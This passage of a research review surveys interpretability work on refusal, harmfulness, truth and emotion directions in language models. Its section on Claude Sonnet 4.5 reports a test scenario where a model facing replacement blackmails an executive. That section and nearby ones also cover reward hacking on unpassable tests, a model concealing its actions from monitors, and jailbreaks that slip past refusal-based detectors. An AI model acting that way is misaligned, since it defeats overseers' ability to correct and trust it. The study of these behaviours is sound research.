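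Cones for truth and refusal are thus similar in that both reach five dimensions in larger models and become unreliable in smaller ones. However, the truth cones may not represent truth. The right answer to a true statement was always "Yes", so a direction that simply makes the model say "No" would pass the removal test. Asking whether the statement is false in half of the prompts would solve this problem. Adding negated statements wouldn't, since "Yes" is also the right answer to a true negated statement.

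### Eleven kinds of refusal

The work on cones concerned harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two contain requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

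For each set, Joad and colleagues computed the mean difference from ordinary requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which is far above chance, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Most of the directions therefore overlap considerably but are clearly different. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for missing information or abilities.

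Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Gemma refused at least 92 percent of each group whichever direction was added. Llama and Qwen gave similar results, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50 percent. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since the directions' effects can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. But the wording of the refusals differed. For example, the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

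Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (lowest to highest of eleven) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all eleven kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The earlier example can explain why directions act alike when added but not when removed. The model again refuses when two numbers add up to more than 3. Requests for help with a crime now give (4, 0), incomplete requests give (0, 4), and ordinary requests give (0, 0). The two mean differences are perpendicular, but adding either one to an ordinary request brings the total to 4, so the model refuses. If the first direction is removed, the model stops refusing crime requests but still refuses incomplete ones. An equal mixture of both kinds gives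 a mean difference of (2, 2). Removing that direction stops both kinds of refusal, because (4, 0) becomes (2, −2) and (0, 4) becomes (−2, 2), which both total 0. As with negation and truth, one direction can cover several cases if the data used to find it include them.

A sparse autoencoder analysis supports the idea of a shared component. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many more were specific to one or a few. The sizes of the removal effects are less certain. Joad and colleagues write that removing a general safety direction made refusals collapse in several safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 14 percent it achieved on the pooled test.

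### How many directions an intervention needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest dimension of a subspace that reliably controls a behaviour. Adding directions from the subspace must produce the behaviour and removing the subspace must suppress it, while the replies stay coherent. Control should improve as the subspace grows to that dimension and then level off.

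The experiments tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusal, they compared harmful with harmless requests. One dimension was enough in both models, and adding more brought little improvement, which agrees with the result of Arditi and colleagues.

For refusal in general contexts, they compared replies that declined harmless questions with replies that answered them. They then tried to suppress refusal in models instructed to refuse every request. Five dimensions weren't enough, since removing the subspace had little effect on refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it had an effect but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the safety subspaces did little to suppress general refusal either.

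The result for safety refusal is stronger than the one for general refusal. A one-dimensional subspace works for safety refusal, which proves that one dimension is enough. But Wang and colleagues built their subspaces for general refusal in only three ways, so the failures at five dimensions don't rule out a better subspace with five dimensions, or even one. General refusal may also be a different behaviour from safety refusal. A model that declines a harmless question because it was instructed to is following that instruction, so stopping the refusal means making the model disobey. That could be hard even if the refusal itself had a simple representation.

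### Why the counts are not comparable

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers counted. A dash means that none of these studies made the count.

| What the study counted | Sentiment | Truth | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions a probe needs | – | 1 for simple statements, if the training data include negations (Vicidomini) | – |
| Directions that describe the variation | Fewer than for political leaning or depression (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | 2 at some layers (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) | – |
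| Directions an intervention needs | 1, with no gain from 2 or 3 (Tigges and colleagues) | 1 (Yu and colleagues) | 1 for safety; none found up to 5 for general contexts (Wang and colleagues) |
| Alternatives that each work | – | At least 5 in larger models (Yu and colleagues) | Up to 5 (Wollschläger and colleagues) |

The familiar counts of one, two and five directions each come from a different row of the table. The concepts look more alike when compared within the same row. One direction is enough to change much of a model's behaviour for sentiment, simple truths and safety refusal. Describing a concept may still take more than one direction. For example, some researchers report that emotions are arranged in a circle.

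For all three concepts, a direction that works on narrow data often works less well on more varied data. The trained sentiment direction reversed every prediction on template reviews but only about half on real reviews. Truth directions found from affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, and directions found from one kind of refusal often leave other kinds in place. Extrapolating this pattern from sentiment to refusal is better supported than extrapolating any particular number of dimensions.

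### A common scale

To compare how many directions sentiment, truth and refusal need, researchers would have to study all three in the same models, with the same search method and the same standard of success. They would need several forms of each concept, such as reviews from different domains, affirmative and negated statements, and different kinds of refusal. They would use one form only for testing.

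For each number of dimensions, researchers would search for the subspace with the greatest effect on the model's behaviour, while keeping side effects within a fixed limit. They would then measure its effect on the form they had left out, as a share of the effect of replacing the entire activation. The concept's dimension would be the number of dimensions at which this share stops rising. Random subspaces of the same size would serve as a control.

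Measuring the effect of one direction as a share of the effect of all directions matters because some texts are harder to influence than others. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues reversed 58.3 percent of predictions by swapping the relevant activations along the sentiment direction, and 97 percent by swapping them along all directions. The sentiment direction alone therefore produced about 60 percent as many reversals as all directions together. There is no comparable figure for truth or refusal.

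No published study seems to have run the full test on all three concepts. Wang and colleagues' definition comes closest, but they applied it only to refusal and left other behaviours to future work. The two cone studies used the same search method and some of the same model families, but Yu and colleagues counted changed yes-or-no answers, while Wollschläger and colleagues judged whole replies to harmful requests. Neither study included sentiment.

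## Emotion steering that changes refusal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun and colleagues tested whether emotion affects refusal. They built directions from emotional text, steered chat models along them and counted refusals. Steering along the arousal direction changed refusal rates by up to 82 percentage points. This is causal evidence that the proxy concept, arousal, is connected to the target concept, refusal, but it is less clear what connects them.

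### From emotion labels to two axes

Sun and colleagues started with GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 short texts with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral". For each emotion, they computed the difference in mean last-token activations between texts with that emotion and neutral texts. They also prompted the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

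Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, was used to get two axes from the 27 vectors. The emotions' positions along the first direction correlated at 0.89 with the valence ratings. No single direction matched arousal well (the highest correlation was 0.54). Weighted combinations of several directions raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and these combinations became the axes.

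The last two figures overstate how well the axes match human ratings, because they compare the axes with the same ratings used to determine them. In a more independent test, using human ratings of 44,728 English words, the words' positions on the valence axis correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and their positions on the arousal axis at only 0.23. The arousal axis therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in how intense people find words, yet it controls refusal better than the valence axis does. Sun and colleagues point out that intensity depends on context, which isolated words lack.

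The choice of emotions is another reason to doubt the arousal label. Llama gave only two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, a negative arousal rating. The next lowest were relief and remorse, and GoEmotions has no label for calm or serenity. The low end of the axis may therefore represent something closer to dejection than to calm.

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Sun and colleagues report the same arrangement inside models. They fitted a circle to the emotions' positions and divided the average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is reasonable in Llama and weak in Qwen3-14B.

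*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used labels from the same collection and found that emotion representations in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B formed a V, with neutral emotions at the point and pleasant and unpleasant ones along the two arms. This shape would be expected if most strongly pleasant or unpleasant emotions are also intense. The positions still matched human valence and arousal ratings in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Both studies therefore support the valence and arousal scales, but the circle may depend on the model and the method.

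### Steering along the arousal axis

Sun and colleagues added multiples of each axis to Llama's activations at every layer and token. A separate model then judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the results for the arousal axis at 0.45 in either direction, the greatest strength they report. A dash means they give no figure.

| Test prompts | No steering | Lower arousal | Higher arousal |
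|---|---|---|---|
| OKTest (harmless) | 20% | 86% | – |
| XSTest (harmless) | 8% | 86% | – |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 87% | about 94% | about 5% |

Steering along nine random directions changed refusal by no more than 2 to 3 points at any strength, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the effect. Steering along the valence axis had less consistent effects. On XSTest, steering toward unpleasantness raised refusal from 8 to 55 percent and steering toward pleasantness lowered it to 2 percent, but there was no such clear pattern on other test sets.

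The figures in the table overstate the effect of steering on a model that still works properly. At a strength of 0.45, between 29 and 71 percent of the replies under arousal steering were unlike normal output. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2 percent of replies were abnormal, but the effect on refusal was also much smaller. Lowering arousal by 0.20 raised refusal on HarmBench from 86.5 to 91.5 percent, and raising it by 0.10 lowered refusal to 82.5 percent.

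Qwen3-14B gives cleaner evidence because almost all of its replies remained normal under steering. Its refusal rate on HarmBench ranged from 67.0 to 95.5 percent, though this took about seven times as much steering. The arousal axis therefore seems linked to refusal, but less strongly than the change from 20 to 86 percent suggests.

Refusal also doesn't simply follow how intense the model's writing sounds. Steering toward low arousal made Llama refuse most harmless prompts but had little effect on the tone of its ordinary writing. Sun and colleagues used an automatic rater to score the arousal of the model's responses to 130 emotionally neutral prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The strongest steering toward low arousal lowered the score by only 0.16, while the strongest steering toward high arousal raised it by 0.50. Steering toward pleasantness raised it nearly as much, by 0.49.

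The effects of individual emotion vectors are harder to explain. Adding the vector for any one of anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy or excitement made Llama refuse more harmful requests. Llama rated excitement as very pleasant and as the most arousing of the 27 emotions, so on both axes we would expect its vector to reduce refusal. Adding it at a strength of 0.10 instead raised refusal from 86.5 to 90.5 percent.

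Sun and colleagues explain such results by saying that each emotion mixes valence and arousal. This can't account for excitement or joy, which are high on both. A more likely explanation is that all six vectors share a component that distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, and that this component raises refusal. The method for finding the axes first subtracts the average emotion vector, so the axes wouldn't include this component.

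### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion steering affects refusal through particular words, which they call lexical mediation. Llama began 83.4 percent of its refusals with "I", usually in "I can't", compared with 4.6 percent of its helpful replies. It began 19.1 percent of its helpful replies with "Here". If refusing and complying words lie in different emotional regions of activation space, steering by emotion also changes which words the model is likely to start with.

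In the last layer, a model scores each token by how well the token's vector matches the activation. Suppose a steering vector lowers the score of "I" by 2 and raises the score of "Here" by 1. The odds of "I" against "Here" then fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. If "I" leads to refusal, a 90 percent chance of refusing a harmful request (odds of 9 to 1) drops to 31 percent, and a 20 percent chance of refusing a harmless one drops to about 1 percent. Neither drop comes from a change in how the model assesses the request.

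The first-token probabilities fit this account. Without steering, words that begin refusals, such as "I", had 89.6 percent of the first-token probability on HarmBench, and the model refused 86.5 percent of requests. With arousal raised by 0.30, the two figures fell to 65.4 and 59.5 percent. With arousal lowered by 0.30, they rose to 96.8 and 93.5 percent. But this doesn't show that the words cause the change in refusal, since anything that made the model more likely to refuse would also make those words more likely.

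To test causation, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 characteristic words at their first-token values throughout each reply. Refusal fell from 86.5 to 26.0 percent, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. When they also lowered arousal by 0.10, freezing the characteristic words reduced refusal from 90.0 to 44.0 percent. They conclude that both refusal and the steering effect collapse when the model can't adjust these words' scores.

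The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Freezing the words increased the steering effect, the difference between the steered and unsteered models, from 3.5 points to 18. Lexical mediation could still be the explanation, because the frozen scores came from the steered model's first token and already included the shift. A better test would freeze the words at their unsteered scores and check that the replies stay readable, since a model whose score for "I" stays high at every step may repeat "I".

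Another difficulty is that, given the positions of the words, valence should control refusal better than arousal, but the experiment showed the reverse. Refusing words averaged −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while complying words averaged 0.012 and about 0, so the gap is roughly three times as large for valence. The paper also gives the angle between the two groups as 256 degrees, which would mean they differ mostly in arousal, but the averages don't produce that angle.

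The same arousal axis also changed sycophancy. On a set of multiple-choice political questions, lowering arousal by 0.30 reduced Llama's rate of agreement with the user's stated opinion from 78 to 61 percent, and raising arousal by the same amount increased the rate to 84 percent. The explanation fits these results less well, because the multiple-choice answers didn't need words like "can't" or "Here". Sun and colleagues say steering may also affect planning or attention in ways they didn't measure, and the sycophancy results make that likely.

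### A link through words is not a shared idea of harm

If lexical mediation is right, the connection between emotion and refusal depends on how models happen to phrase refusals. A developer could train a model to begin its refusals with cheerful words and its helpful replies with flat ones. Steering toward pleasantness might then increase refusal without changing which requests the model represents as harmful. The link would be causal and useful to know about, but it wouldn't justify applying claims about how models represent emotion to how they represent harm.

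The steering results are no evidence that the model's judgment of harm changed. Lowering arousal made the model refuse both harmless and harmful prompts more often, as if it had become readier to refuse anything. A model that had become better at recognising harm would refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, makes a similar distinction in its title, which describes emotional steering as shifting the "decision criterion" for hazards, meaning how readily the model calls something hazardous. Models can also refuse a request without judging it harmful, so refusal rates alone are a poor measure of that judgment.

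The refusal direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method overlaps only slightly with the plane of the two emotion axes. The angle between them is 86.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.06. At a strength of 0.30, steering against the refusal direction cut refusal of harmful HarmBench requests to 2 percent, while raising arousal by the same amount left it at about 59 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may have several routes to the same behaviour and that emotion is one of them.

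### Emotional requests

Users can express emotion in a prompt, even though they can't add vectors to a model's activations. *EmoRSS* placed first-person statements of distress before requests whose content stayed the same. Distress is unpleasant (low valence) and intense (high arousal), and these two properties have opposite effects on refusal.

*EmoRSS* reports that the share of harmless requests left unanswered rose from 5.7 to 22.9 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 18.2 to 21.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though Llama's increase was only a handful of requests. Compliance with harmful requests stayed near zero. Distress moved the models' internal representations of harmless requests toward refusal along a probe direction by 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations, and hardly moved those of harmful requests.

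These failures to answer included replies that comforted the user and ignored the question. In one case, Llama explained how to write a story involving deception when the user claimed to feel calm, but declined and suggested a mental health professional when the user claimed to feel distressed. The model may have been responding to the distress itself, rather than rating the request as more dangerous or just favoring gloomy words.

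To test whether the shift toward refusal caused the extra failures, the researchers reversed it within 32 sparse autoencoder features aligned with the probe direction. Reversing it at its natural size lowered Qwen's failure rate by 4.2 points, about a quarter of the increase. They had to multiply the reversal by 10 in Qwen and 20 in Llama to bring both rates down to 7.3 percent, which is below Llama's rate for calm requests. The larger reversals show that these features influence refusal, but not that they account for most of the effect of distress.

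Experiments on models that read both images and text conflict more directly with the idea that arousal lowers refusal. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added emotional cues to harmful requests in five such models. Every combination of high or low valence and high or low arousal made the models comply less. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 71.6 percent of the neutral requests, 53.0 percent of those with pleasant, low-arousal cues and 35.1 percent of those with unpleasant, low-arousal cues. Unpleasant cues generally reduced compliance more than pleasant ones, which barely affected one of the models, Pixtral-12B.

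Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as emotion making models slow down and think more carefully. Alternatively, any personal remark before a harmful request may make the request look unusual. They compared only against the plain request, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Also comparing against an unemotional remark of the same length would help.

The table sets these results beside the steering experiments.

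| Change to the model or request | Valence | Arousal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering up the arousal axis | Little change | Higher | Less refusal |
| Adding the joy or excitement vector | Higher | Higher | More refusal |
| Distress before a harmless request | Lower | Higher | More refusal |
| Any emotional cue before a harmful request (image-and-text models) | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | Less compliance |

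Only the first row supports the rule that higher arousal means less refusal. The last three rows fit a simpler pattern, in which emotional content of any kind makes models more cautious. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) provides some independent support for a role for arousal, though the effect of valence was larger. Compared with a neutral state, the probability of unsafe behaviour fell by 21.7 percent at low arousal and by 52.7 percent at low valence.

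Separating the two scales is difficult in practice. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses images of fear and sadness because fear should be the more intense of the two. In the images it kept, however, sadness had the higher average arousal rating (3.75, compared with 3.41 for fear), so higher arousal in fear can't explain any difference between the emotions.

### A valence axis that steers only some models

Even findings about emotion alone may not hold from one model family to another. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. He averaged the activations for each category and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. This direction tracked valence, though nobody had labelled the passages as positive or negative.

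On a standard set of film-review sentences, the direction separated positive from negative with an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Radwan could read valence in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, but steering with the direction changed the sentiment of the output only in Llama and Mistral. The correlation between steering strength and sentiment was 0.32 to 0.45 in those two families and below 0.05 in Qwen and Gemma. A base version of Mistral responded to steering as well as the instruct version did, so post-training doesn't seem to explain the difference between families.

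Radwan measured the effect of removing the direction with a sentiment probe trained on each model's activations, not with the model's own answers. Removing the direction reduced the probe's accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama and by 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, where steering had failed. These results don't contradict the failed steering, because they show that the probe depends on the direction, not that Qwen uses it when it writes.

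The steering may also have been too weak for Qwen. Sun and colleagues changed refusal in two Qwen3 models, but only at about seven times the strength that Llama needed. Until someone tests each family over a wide enough range of strengths, a failure to steer may only mean that the steering was too weak. Either way, a researcher who had tested valence only in Llama would have predicted the wrong result for Qwen at the strengths Radwan used.

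Radwan also ran seven tests of the same method on categories such as types of object, including the 500 concepts from *AXBENCH*, and the results were at or near chance. He concludes that the method suits concepts that come in degrees, as valence does. He didn't try it on refusal or harmfulness. Harmfulness comes in degrees too, but the method finds whatever varies most across the texts, and what varies most across a set of requests could easily be their topic.

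### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion in a commercial model comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, covering 100 topics, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary during unemotional conversations.

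The two directions along which the resulting vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence and 0.66 with human ratings of arousal, across the 45 emotions that had ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a sanity check, because they expect even a simple model of word meanings to give a similar result. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that neighbouring emotions have nearly identical vectors in a base model too. For example, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

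In one test of whether the vectors only detect emotional vocabulary, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When only the dose changed, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, apparently in response to the danger of an overdose. This makes emotion a somewhat better proxy for harmfulness, which can also depend on one detail in an otherwise ordinary request.

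#### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, had the model choose between them in pairs, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess, from its choices. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

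Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher Elo scores (correlation 0.71), and those activating the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74). To test causation, the researchers steered with one vector at a time on the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time against a given alternative would be chosen about 77 percent of the time.

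Across 35 vectors, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how much it changed them was 0.85. Vectors that were better detectors therefore tended to have larger steering effects, unlike in the comparisons of probes with mean differences. The two findings are compatible because these vectors were computed with the same formula for different emotions, while the earlier studies compared different formulas for one concept.

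#### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

The study also measured behaviour that matters more for safety. In one scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. The table gives the blackmail rates when the researchers added or subtracted a vector scaled to 5 percent of the typical activation size.

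| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend on valence alone. Weak steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. If we counted only blackmail, this would look like an improvement.

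Reward hacking, where a model satisfies a test without doing the task properly, showed a similar pattern. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 percent with the "desperate" vector subtracted to about 70 percent with it added. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65 percent with the vector subtracted to about 10 percent with it added. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated while its writing showed no sign of emotion. Emotion vectors can therefore change a decision without making the text sound emotional, and this is hard to explain as a preference for emotional words.

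Sofroniew and colleagues found a trade-off between sycophancy and harshness. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more willing to support a user's delusions, and subtracting them made it harsher. The result for "calm" conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, who found less sycophancy at low arousal, so the arousal result didn't carry over even to another test of sycophancy. The two studies used different models and different tests, one measuring agreement on multiple-choice questions and the other judging free replies. The low end of Sun and colleagues' axis also may not mean calm.

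### What the Claude study says about harmful requests

Sofroniew and colleagues report no experiment that steers with an emotion vector and counts refusals of harmful requests. Their evidence linking emotion vectors to refusal is mostly observational. In one transcript, a user wanted a game to keep young, low-income players spending on features based on chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms, and less active by the time it refused and offered other help. The vector was also active in refusals during training, such as one about designing features to addict children.

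Anger may contribute to these refusals, or it may just accompany text about wrongdoing. Adding an anger vector to Llama increased refusal, which makes a causal role plausible. This result also counts against a simple arousal account, since anger is among the most intense emotions.

The preference experiment comes closest to testing whether emotion steering changes refusal, because its activities included unsafe ones. But choosing between two activities differs from refusing one. The average gain from steering with "blissful" would also raise the fraud activity's score only from 583 to 795, still far below the score for formatting data. A comparison with the base model suggests that the aversion to unsafe activities comes from post-training. The two models had very similar preferences, except that the post-trained model liked misaligned and unsafe activities less.

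Post-training also made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and those such as "playful" and "exuberant" less active. This is a shift toward lower valence and arousal, and steering Llama in that direction made it refuse more. The shift fits the idea that safety training and emotional tone are linked, but post-training changes many things at once, so one may not cause the other.

Sofroniew and colleagues expect that these findings may apply to other concepts, but that isn't evidence about refusal either. They don't test the expectation, and the concepts they name just before stating it are hunger, fatigue, physical discomfort and disorientation. Like emotions, these are human states that a model learns about from stories. Extending the findings to refusal is a much larger step, because refusal is an action that post-training shapes heavily.

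### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may represent the situation the model is in, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly pick them up. If this is right, steering with "desperate" would work by making the model act as if it had run out of options, and emotion would be a proxy for the model's representation of its situation.

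Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which pleasant emotion vectors increased destructive actions and unpleasant ones reduced them. Desperation is also unpleasant, but it rose before reward hacking. A vector for paranoia, an intense emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for perfectionism, a personality trait. Both could put the model in a situation that calls for care. On this view, one explanation covers results that would otherwise need a different emotion to explain each behaviour.

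The argument doesn't rule out emotions. People who feel paranoid behave differently from people who feel desperate, so opposite effects aren't surprising. Peiris replies that assigning a new emotion to every new behaviour makes the emotional account hard to refute, and proposes a test that could favour either side. In some episodes, Mythos Preview hid what it had done, and Anthropic found active sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation. Anthropic didn't report whether the emotion vectors were active in those episodes. If they were inactive, a monitor that tracks only desperation or anger would miss that kind of deception.

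## Refusal, harmfulness and not knowing as separate signals

Emotion and refusal are different enough that a finding about one needs testing before it is applied to the other. Even in two much closer pairs, one concept can be a poor substitute for the other. Refusal and harmfulness are close because harm is a main reason chat models refuse. Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds may be closer still, because the replies can look almost the same.

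### Refusal as a stand-in for harmfulness

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, so it could just as naturally have been called a "harmfulness direction". According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers often assumed that it represented harmfulness and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. This works as long as the model refuses all harmful requests and no others.

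Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where harmfulness and refusal do not coincide in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request. When the researchers removed these tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal forms at the added tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt.

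At each position, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. These clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal. To tell the two apart, the researchers checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, looking separately at harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
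|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and at the end of the prompt they grouped by what the model was about to do. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but found the grouping by harmfulness only at the last token of the request.

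Harmful requests share topics and vocabulary, so the first grouping might reflect wording rather than a judgment about harm. The second row of the table makes this less likely. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, yet these requests were closer to the harmless cluster.

### A question that separates the two directions

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and so did adding the refusal direction. Counting refusals therefore can't show what either direction represents. A model might refuse because it now represents the request as harmful, or because the steering directly made a refusal more likely.

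Zhao and colleagues designed a question that the model should answer in opposite ways depending on which of these explanations is correct. The prompt stated what the user wanted, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" sounds like a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. The table shows the typical answers for two of their examples. A dash marks a combination that the examples don't cover.

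| The user wants to | No steering | Harmfulness direction added | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly | – | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | – | No | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". A vector that only promoted refusal words would have made "No" more likely, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgment of harm.

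The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. With this direction added, the model answered that making a bomb could not cause harm. Adding a harmfulness direction should have made "Certainly" more likely, so the refusal direction clearly represents something else. Zhao and colleagues also conclude from the cake example that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged, but the example may not show this. If the direction pushes the model toward "No" whatever the question, it could have made the cake seem slightly more harmful without changing the answer. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped in half of the prompts, would avoid this problem.

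A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting the words models use to refuse. They expect that without the two fixed answers, steering would produce a mixture of actual refusals and replies similar to "No". So the refusal direction may be a proxy for a way of opening a reply rather than for the decision to decline. Sun and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for how emotion steering affects refusal.

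The distinction matters most for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. A monitor that used the refusal direction to detect harm would therefore miss the same harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was right 75 percent of the time on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

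### How far apart the directions are

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar figure of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers derived the GPT-OSS harmfulness direction from matched pairs of requests. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones by about five standard deviations, so the low similarity doesn't mean they failed to find harmfulness.

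A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default. The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, found that it peaks around layer 12 and drops between layers 20 and 28. The study found the same general structure in five model families.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the refusal and harmfulness signals at every layer of a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction throughout, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The model detected harm in its middle layers in much the same way across languages, but it refused more reliably in some languages than in others. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction at layer 10, the effect faded before it reached the output.

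Ivanova's experiments left open whether a model that seldom refuses in some languages fails to recognise harm in those languages or recognises it and answers anyway. In this multilingual model, recognising harm seems not to have led reliably to refusal, though Ivanova's own model may have failed to recognise the harm.

### Kinds of harm

Harmfulness may be too broad to treat as one concept. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, followed seven categories of harm through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the final instruct model. The categories were discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each, they computed the mean difference between 1,000 harmful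 prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

The seven directions stayed separate throughout training. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse remained close together, privacy was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Most of this arrangement settled early in pretraining. The largest single change came during supervised fine-tuning, which also moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to a general harm direction.

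Some of the arrangement comes from the prompts, not from training. It was partly visible in the untrained network, where the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with a very high AUROC. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, so the directions must have picked up differences in vocabulary or form. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC in early versions of the model fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network.

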